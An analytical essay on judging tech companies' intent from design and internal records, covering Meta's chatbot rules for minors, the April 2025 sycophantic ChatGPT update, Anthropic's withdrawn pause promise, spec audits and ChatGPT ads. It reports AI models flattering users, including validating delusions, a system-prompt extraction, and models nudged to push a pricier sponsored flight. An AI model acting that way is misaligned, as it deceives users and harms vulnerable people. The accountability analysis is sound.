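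Four months later, Reuters obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

The document scores well on most of the grading questions. Meta confirmed that it was authentic, that the rules were in force, and that legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved them. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta removed them and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Several departments are unlikely to have all missed a written rule on such an obviously sensitive subject, though one approver could miss a bad example in a document of that length.

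According to the document, the rules did not necessarily describe the replies Meta preferred. They show that Meta permitted romantic conversations with children, but not that it wanted them. Even so, the permission makes it less likely that the chatbots learned this behavior without anyone at the company having considered it.

### Parental controls and the New Mexico filings

A new set of internal documents became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general was already suing Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state alleges that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots after safety staff warned that the bots were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

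Parents at first had no way to switch these chatbots off. Users could see that the control was missing, but a missing feature is poor evidence of intent because the company may never have thought of it. The filings suggest that the company did consider this control. In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

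This message is second-hand at best, because its writer was relaying what the group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument, and a decision to delay a control can turn into a refusal by the time it reaches the people who asked for it. The message is good evidence that employees wanted the control and that somebody senior turned them down. Attributing the refusal to Zuckerberg would require his own message, minutes of the meeting, or testimony from someone who was there.

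In the same filings, an employee wrote in February 2024 that Zuckerberg thought the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-age characters for romance. According to a meeting summary from the same month, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to give adults more freedom to talk about sex. These accounts are also second-hand, so anyone who relies on the message about parental controls should give them similar weight. Together they describe an executive who supported some limits for minors and rejected others.

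Meta accused New Mexico of selecting documents to give a misleading picture. The state's own filings included the limits that Zuckerberg supported, so the selection was not entirely one-sided, but only Meta and the state know what else is in the files. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. The verdict did not settle who had rejected parental controls for chatbots.

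### ChatGPT's source links

When ChatGPT searches the web, it shows links to its sources. OpenAI presented this feature in 2024 as a way to connect people with original content, and the links do make it easy for readers to reach a publisher's site. They also make an answer look more trustworthy, even if nobody clicks on them.

In September 2026, a court filing in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft revealed that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had described AI products as already "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). He expected them to become more substitutive as they improved. The publishers argue that such warnings from employees show the companies knew their products would compete with journalism.

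If an answer substitutes for an article, most readers have little reason to click the link beneath it. Turley had authority over the product and access to its data, so the warning is strong evidence that OpenAI knew the links might not send publishers many readers. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI added them, because a team could expect few people to use the links and still believe they would help readers check an answer.

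The same filing quotes Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who called the alleged copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". This is Hecht's opinion of how the companies obtained their training material, and it has no bearing on the links.

The best measure of what the links do is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the links appear. An investigator should request the figures by type of question, because someone choosing a hotel is more likely to click than someone checking a date. It would also help to know whether OpenAI tested more prominent links and, if so, why it kept the present ones.

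### How the outside readings compare with the records

| Product | What the design suggested | What the records showed | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime | Cancelling was hard because Amazon wanted to keep members | Cancellations fell after the process launched; leaders allegedly rejected easier versions to protect revenue | Largely, though no jury ruled on purpose |
| TikTok's time limit | An easily dismissed limit would do little | Use fell by 1.4%; TikTok judged success by public trust | Yes, and the records added a motive |
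| Instagram and YouTube | The features were there to hold attention | Both companies had growth or viewing goals; Meta sought very young users | Yes on attention; the malice finding concerns disregard for safety |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Either the rules were lax or the model was misbehaving | Written rules permitted romantic conversations with children | The records favoured lax rules |
| Parental controls at Meta | Either neglect or a deliberate omission | Staff asked and somebody senior refused; Zuckerberg reportedly backed other limits | They pointed to a deliberate omission, but not clearly to whose |
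| ChatGPT's source links | OpenAI wanted to send readers to publishers | The head of ChatGPT thought AI products largely replaced publishers | They cast doubt on the effect, but not necessarily the aim |

None of these records cleared a company that outsiders had suspected. But litigated cases are not a random sample, because lawyers prefer to sue when they already have a whistleblower, a leak or a badly hurt client. The records therefore don't show that suspicious readings of a design are nearly always right.

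Suppose outsiders accuse 100 companies of exploiting their users on purpose, and 40 of the accusations are correct. Lawyers sue 30 of those 40 companies but only 10 of the other 60, because they have better tips about the guilty ones. The internal documents from these lawsuits will confirm 30 accusations out of 40, or 75 per cent, although outsiders were right only 40 per cent of the time.

A second kind of selection decides which lawsuits reach a jury. George Priest and Benjamin Klein analysed it in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In a simple version of their model, the two sides go to trial only if:

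(P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub>) × J > C

P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, J is the amount at stake, and C is the total the two sides would save by settling. If $6 million is at stake and a settlement would save $2 million, their estimates have to differ by more than a third for the case to go to trial. When a damning email convinces both sides that the plaintiff will win, they have good reason to settle, and the email may stay secret. A document that clearly exonerates the company can also end a case quietly. The cases that go to trial therefore tend to be those with uncertain outcomes.

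The model leaves out how one verdict affects thousands of similar lawsuits, an effect that has mattered a great deal in Los Angeles. In July 2026 the second test plaintiff dropped a claim against Meta without payment, days before jury selection. Meta had argued that the plaintiff, a minor, averaged only 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Goldman says both sides are trying to "curate" the test trials to get favourable results. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another plaintiff on 30 October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled the remaining claims three days later, ending the trial during jury selection. Kaley's is therefore still the only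 one of these Los Angeles cases that a jury has decided.

The FTC's study could provide a fairer comparison, because the agency put the same questions to all seven companies, whether or not incriminating documents had already been found. Opposing lawyers also did not choose which records the FTC would see, though seven well-known companies are not a random sample either.

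## A full case: the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI voluntarily explained its April 2025 update to ChatGPT within about a week, and some of its employees told reporters more that November. An investigator can therefore go through the case date by date and compare what outsiders could fairly have concluded at each point with what came out later.

### The first weekend

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout finished the next day, and Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that the new version was flattering them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT answered, "That's incredibly powerful". When another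 user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Screenshots like these are a poor sample, because people share the most ridiculous replies and some users were baiting the chatbot. But so many people noticed a change right after a release that the update was very probably the cause. By Sunday an outsider could conclude that OpenAI had shipped a more flattering model, but couldn't tell why it had done so.

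The flattery also broke a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote there that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The rule is good evidence that OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the release, but weaker evidence that it wanted to avoid it, since publishing a rule takes little effort.

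Late on Sunday OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) reproduces the change to the prompt, as extracted by a user known for getting round chatbots' restrictions. OpenAI had apparently deleted an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and added one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Even if the new prompt reduced the flattery, that wouldn't show that the old one had caused it. Romero saw no intent to flatter in the old wording, which seems right, since a chatbot can match someone's tone and still tell them that their business plan is bad.

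By Tuesday, outsiders had at least two theories. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that OpenAI had been A/B testing personalities, and that users preferred flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons but found them too much when every answer was flattering. Romero thought the episode was partly intentional, and that OpenAI had wanted disguised flattery to keep users coming back but had failed to disguise it.

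Piper's theory doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have wanted flattery. Romero's depends on the company's aims, and there was little public evidence of those. Romero relied partly on a remark by Mikhail Parakhin, a former head of Microsoft's Bing, that training for sycophancy was necessary. Romero inferred from it that OpenAI had told its raters to reward flattery, but Parakhin's opinion is poor evidence of OpenAI's instructions.

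### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) was delighted by OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the training stage that went wrong, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals and decides how much weight each one gets. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

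An invented example shows how small the changes can be. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model can reply with honest criticism or with praise. The primary signal gives the criticism 0.7 and the praise 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the criticism leads by:

0.1 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.1 − 0.4w

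The criticism scores higher as long as w is below 0.25. Suppose w starts at 0.18 and engineers test two changes that each add 0.05. Either change alone raises w to 0.23, so the criticism still scores higher, but both together raise it to 0.28, and training favours praise. OpenAI described something similar, saying that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

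Nobody in this example wants flattery. The engineers want good replies and use ratings as a stand-in for quality, but users rate a reply soon after reading it, before anyone has tried to open the cafe.

OpenAI's A/B tests were unlikely to catch the mistake. They compare users' ratings, their preferences between two replies and their usage. These largely measure approval, so a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on them.

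OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had thought the model felt "slightly off". The company had to decide whether to hold the update back on their word alone, and released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call" and said problems with a model's personality could block future launches even if the A/B tests looked good.

By 2 May, an outsider could conclude that OpenAI had given users' approval more weight than its own experts' doubts. The admission is credible because it makes the company look bad. It also supported much of Piper's guess. But OpenAI said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and it didn't say whether people had come back more often with the new model.

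### HH and GG

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, provides much of the missing detail. Engineers made many versions of the April update and A/B tested a handful. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

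Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off, according to one member. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH.

The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be literally true. OpenAI acknowledged having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the channel may have been part of that discussion, while the testers' formal comments on HH mentioned only its tone. Alternatively, OpenAI may have made a clear warning sound vague. The channel's messages from before 25 April, and a list of who read them, would show whether the people who approved HH knew that it flattered users or only that some colleagues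 disliked it.

Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, spoke on the record about how OpenAI measures use. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. The claim that HH did well on this measure still depends on the four unnamed employees.

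OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, which staff called GG. On 29 April, the company wrote that the restored model had "more balanced behavior". But Altman had already written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Anyone who read both statements could have asked whether OpenAI had gone back far enough. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

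According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored GG rather than an even earlier version because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Restoring GG is better evidence than releasing HH that OpenAI accepted some flattery, because the chief executive had publicly named the problem by then. It is not good evidence that OpenAI was protecting user retention, since the improvements alone would explain the choice.

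The company had also received a warning before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar". Senior people therefore knew that some users were having strange conversations, but the emails don't prove that anyone connected these conversations with flattery or knew how common they were.

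### Return visits and time spent

OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. In the same post, it said that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It hoped that people who got real help would "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

OpenAI can consistently reject time spent as a measure and still use return visits, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that with one version of ChatGPT, people spend 30 minutes on each day they use it and 40 per cent come back the next day. With another version, they spend 20 minutes and 44 per cent come back. A company that wanted return visits would ship the second version, and could truthfully say that it wasn't trying to maximise time spent.

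But counting return visits doesn't separate help from flattery any better than counting minutes does. The count is the same whether someone returns because yesterday's spreadsheet formula worked or because they liked being called a genius.

The period over which use is measured also matters. A monthly measure counts people who use a tool only for an occasional big task as fully as those who use it every day, whereas a daily measure favours tools that offer something people want every day, such as companionship. OpenAI mentioned daily, weekly and monthly use in August, but the employees' account of HH and the October growth goal both concern daily use.

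An average can also hide harm to a small group. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If an A/B test gave each version to 10,000 people, about seven in each group would show such signs at that rate. Even if the new version doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI would also have had to look for these people, and in April it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

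Some of these users might return every day and so improve a version's score. In research that OpenAI did with MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the ones who used ChatGPT the most. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or lonely and troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that treats daily use as a sign of success will count many of these people as successes.

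### GPT-5 and the growth goal

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. This is evidence against Romero's theory, because a company that wanted well-disguised flattery would have had little reason to make its model less validating for everyone. It isn't very strong evidence, because the press was by then reporting on users' delusions and OpenAI needed to respond.

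Many users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o, but after a backlash it quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. Altman told reporters at a dinner that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT the way they wanted, without letting those in fragile mental states "get exploited accidentally" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models.

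By November users could also choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had promised this choice on 29 April as part of its response to the sycophancy, so the plan did not come from its wish for growth that autumn. The choice lets people who want warmth have it without imposing it on everyone else, and it also helps OpenAI keep those people as customers. The default personality for new users would be better evidence of OpenAI's intent than the range of options.

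In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

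If their account is accurate, OpenAI had an explicit target for daily use that autumn. The target doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the flattery back, since daily active users can also rise when new people sign up, and a company can make a cold chatbot friendlier without making it dishonest. The memo also came six months after HH, so it can't show why OpenAI released that version.

A December memo is more closely connected to the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman had declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A person who worked on the model said that training on such signals had given daily use "a 'wow' bump". The article also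 reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects.

The December memo doesn't break OpenAI's April commitment, which was to give long-term satisfaction more weight, not to stop using ratings. But by December OpenAI knew that these ratings could make a model flatter people. If that happens in a later version, the company will find it much harder to call the result unforeseen.

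OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said publicly that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. Removing it in 2025 would have been stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because staff then credited the model with big jumps in daily users, according to people involved in training it.

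### What the lawsuits have added

Several lawsuits treat the flattery as deliberate. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed after Alice Carrier's suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to have sycophantic conversations that would keep users "hooked and engaged". According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint also presents sycophancy as a designed feature and quotes OpenAI's explanation of 29 April. In that explanation, OpenAI clearly admitted that the model flattered people but said this resulted from misjudging feedback, so Florida needs other evidence that anyone wanted it.

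On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, arguing that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). But the company says it does not measure success by time spent, and it is hard to infer much about the heaviest users from an average.

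The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States. As of mid-October, none appeared to have made the A/B results for HH public, though New York's attorney general asked for records on sycophancy and user engagement in a multistate subpoena served in June.

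### Three readings of the update

OpenAI may have wanted the flattery, it may have wanted retention and tolerated flattery to get it, or the flattery may have been an error it failed to catch. The table lists the main evidence and its sources.

| Evidence | Who stands behind it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings helped to weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check | OpenAI, publicly | An error in training |
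| OpenAI launched HH although testers felt it was "slightly off" | OpenAI, publicly | A decision to put users' approval first |
| OpenAI tracked return visits | OpenAI and Turley, publicly | An interest in retention |
| HH brought more people back daily | Four unnamed employees | Retention as a reason to launch |
| Model Behavior had a Slack channel about sycophancy | Three unnamed employees | Knowledge of the flattery |
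| OpenAI restored GG after Altman called recent updates sycophantic | Altman's post and the Times's reporting | Tolerance of some flattery |
| OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of 2025 | Four unnamed employees | Growth as a target in October |

The unnamed employees don't amount to eleven independent sources, because the groups may overlap and all of them spoke to the same two reporters. Some may also have wanted to show that they had been right about HH. But OpenAI's own account matches theirs on the main point, that good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts.

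The idea that OpenAI wanted flattery has the least support. The company clearly wanted warmth, and its Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT sound more like an empathetic friend. But that team objected to HH, and training on ratings explains how flattery could have got into the model without anyone asking for it.

There is strong evidence that the flattery arose by mistake. The evidence that the launch was a mistake is weaker, because "slipped through" suggests that nobody noticed, whereas OpenAI says it considered its testers' doubts and overruled them. Whether it knowingly tolerated flattery at that point depends on what the decision-makers understood by "off", and the evidence on that is anonymous. For the few days that HH was live, the public record best supports an error in training followed by a decision that gave too much weight to users' approval. If the employees are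 right about the Slack channel and the return figures, and the people who approved HH had seen both, OpenAI tolerated the flattery in exchange for retention.

The case that OpenAI tolerated flattery is much stronger after the rollback, when it knowingly went back to a model that still flattered people. It may have done so to retain users, to keep the improvements in maths and coding, or both.

The A/B results for the other candidates would help show why OpenAI chose HH. Suppose one of them flattered less, was just as good at coding and brought back almost as many people. Choosing HH over that version, against the tone team's advice, would suggest that OpenAI cared a great deal about even a small gain in return visits. If the other candidates were clearly worse at coding, the choice would be very weak evidence of how much OpenAI valued retention.

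## When a stated commitment is the better evidence

Users could see within days that ChatGPT had started flattering people, but they couldn't have found out how that had happened by chatting with it. The public first learned the explanation from OpenAI.

A company's statement deserves more weight if it is specific enough to turn out false, if outsiders can check it, if breaking it would be expensive or illegal, or if making it hurts the company. Few statements meet all these conditions. A company might promise to erase deleted chats from its servers after 30 days, which is specific, but no user could tell whether it had. Investigators who distrust companies tend to treat design as the real evidence and statements as public relations. That is reasonable for a statement like "our goal isn't to hold your attention", which almost any company would be happy to publish.

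### From slogans to securities filings

One of the five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) is that the company's pursuit of advertising is "always in support of" its mission to benefit humanity. This is a slogan, because any ad that earns money helps pay for the mission, and so almost nothing OpenAI did with ads would clearly contradict the principle.

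A published behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, makes commitments specific enough to test. Anyone can show ChatGPT a bad poem and see whether it breaks the rule against flattery. But OpenAI can rewrite the document at any time, and users ordinarily can't sue over a rude or fawning reply.

A privacy policy has legal force because the FTC can treat a false one as deception. Everalbum, the maker of the photo app Ever, told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 it settled with the FTC and had to delete the pictures, along with the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. Nobody could have told from the app's screens whether the pictures were still on a server, so the FTC's case depended on the written promise.

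Privacy law can also make companies describe their practices more plainly than they otherwise would. OpenAI promises in its advertising principles never to sell users' data to advertisers. On a help page about how it promotes itself on other companies' sites, OpenAI acknowledges that it shares identifiers such as IP addresses and scrambled email addresses with marketing partners, and that some state laws call this "targeted advertising". The two statements are compatible because the help page concerns OpenAI's own advertisements, but someone who had read only the promise might not expect the sharing.

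False statements in securities filings carry the greatest penalties. Under US law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Companies therefore tell investors things they rarely tell users. For instance, Facebook warned for years in its annual reports that its revenue could suffer if people became less engaged with its products.

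Lawyers list every risk they can think of, so mentioning a risk doesn't show that executives expect it. The wording can also mislead. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission charge that it had described the misuse of user data as hypothetical when it knew the misuse had already happened.

### Do AI companies keep their word?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled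 the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

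These scores measure published evidence that companies kept their promises, which is not quite the same as whether they kept them. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and might have a good reason not to publish.

Some of the high scores are also too generous. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated media was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when they did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encryption prevents the detection of some abuse.

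The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of a commitment, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

A commitment with a deadline is easier to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to publish a policy for handling severe AI risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve with published policies in 2025. The other eight clearly failed to meet the commitment, though publishing a policy is easier than following it.

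### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published one of these policies before most of its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for more capable models. A model able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

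On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also said governments had moved slowly, and the strictest requirements would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to meet alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

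Competition was also part of the reasoning. One executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review a nearly complete version. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

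According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. The critics have a strong argument, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition makes pausing harmful. A board member wrote that Anthropic was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he expected to change his mind, and a promise to pause serves the same purpose.

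In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and, by its own account, before reaching the levels it might not be able to handle alone. It says it could instead have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. A company that cared only about seeming to keep its promises would probably have done that. On the public evidence, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, which is different from breaking it but little help to anyone who was relying on it.

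Anthropic credits its original promise with pushing it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons content, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. It kept the promise at that cost but withdrew it when it expected the cost to be much higher. A company's record of keeping low-cost promises is therefore weak evidence of whether it will keep a costly one.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone is more credible than the promise was, because the withdrawal damaged the company's reputation. It is good evidence that Anthropic no longer wants to bind itself to pausing alone, but not that it would never do so. An auditor who tested Claude on 23 February and again on the 25th could not have detected the change from those tests.

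### Checking a specification against behaviour

A long behaviour specification may contain a hundred rules, too many to test with a few well-chosen prompts. *SpecEval* (2025) automates the work with three language models. One writes prompts to test a particular rule, the model being tested answers them, and a third judges whether each answer follows the rule. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent across providers. They looked particularly at whether a company's models satisfied its specification when another of its own models was the judge, since that judge would be hard for the company to dismiss as biased against it.

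The judge still makes mistakes, and they matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 replies. A judge that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good replies would flag 45 violations and about 48 good replies. The auditor would publish a violation rate of 9 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. Having people check a sample of the flagged replies would reveal the problem.

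Even a real violation may only mean that training didn't work. When OpenAI released a new Model Spec in February 2025, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it, and the flattering update two months later broke one of its rules. The rules may also contradict each other, in which case a model can't follow them all, however sincere its developer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve leading models situations in which two reasonable principles conflicted. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and these disagreements often pointed to gaps or contradictions in the specifications.

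An auditor can look for bad faith by comparing rules that cost the company money with rules that don't. If a model flatters users about as often as it gets their preferred date format wrong, the developer probably has trouble training it. If it reliably follows every rule that protects the company but often breaks the ones that might reduce use, the developer may have worked harder on the first group. But some rules are harder to teach than others. Honest criticism, for example, takes more judgement than declining to print song lyrics. Running the same tests on competitors' models helps, because if every developer struggles with a rule, one model's failure to follow it is weak evidence of bad faith.

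What the company does next is also evidence of its intent. It can retrain the model to fit the rule, leave both alone, or quietly rewrite the rule to fit the model. Rewriting the rule would suggest that the company was never very serious about it, unless the company can explain what was wrong with it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI published its advertising principles on 16 January 2026, more than three weeks before it showed any ads, so investigators can compare the principles with what it built. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the 9 February launch to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and OpenAI had reported revenue from them at a rate of $1 billion a year.

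| Principle | What OpenAI says it has built | What would breach it | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer independence | Ads with a "sponsored" label, separate from the answer | Answers that favour a company because it advertises | Partly, with a great many trials |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks | An advertiser receives a user's chats or personal details | Rarely |
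| Choice and control | Ad-free paid plans, an opt-out on the Free plan and a switch for personalisation | No way to avoid ads, or a switch that does nothing | Mostly |
| Long-term value | A promise not to optimise for time spent | Choosing between versions of ChatGPT by how long people stay | No |
| Mission alignment | Ads that help fund free access | Nothing clear | No |

The best outside evidence so far comes from Emma Lurie and three colleagues, who created 91 test accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. The researchers designed the accounts to resemble people in neighbourhoods with different incomes, and the poorer ones saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds of seeing an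 ad by 0.98, so an account $20,000 richer had odds about a third lower. The researchers couldn't say why, though advertisers' targeting or differences in the conversations might explain the gap. None of the five principles rules out such a gap.

Showing ads separately from answers doesn't prove that the ads don't influence the answers. Such influence would be easy to build in. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, after the operator gently nudged them to do so. OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects ads in a separate system from the one that writes replies. If so, an advertiser's bid can't easily change an answer while ChatGPT is writing it. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't see whether training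 has subtly tilted the answers towards a product.

Because the Free plan has an ad-free option, an auditor could run a fairly clean test by asking the same questions about hotels from free accounts with and without ads, before and after a hotel chain starts advertising. If the chain's hotels come up more often only in the accounts with ads, something is probably influencing the answers as ChatGPT writes them. If they come up more often in both, the cause could be a change in training, but it could also be a wave of good reviews. The test would have to be large. With 1,000 answers from each kind of account, a rise from 10 to 12 per cent could easily be chance, but with 5,000 it would be hard to dismiss as chance.

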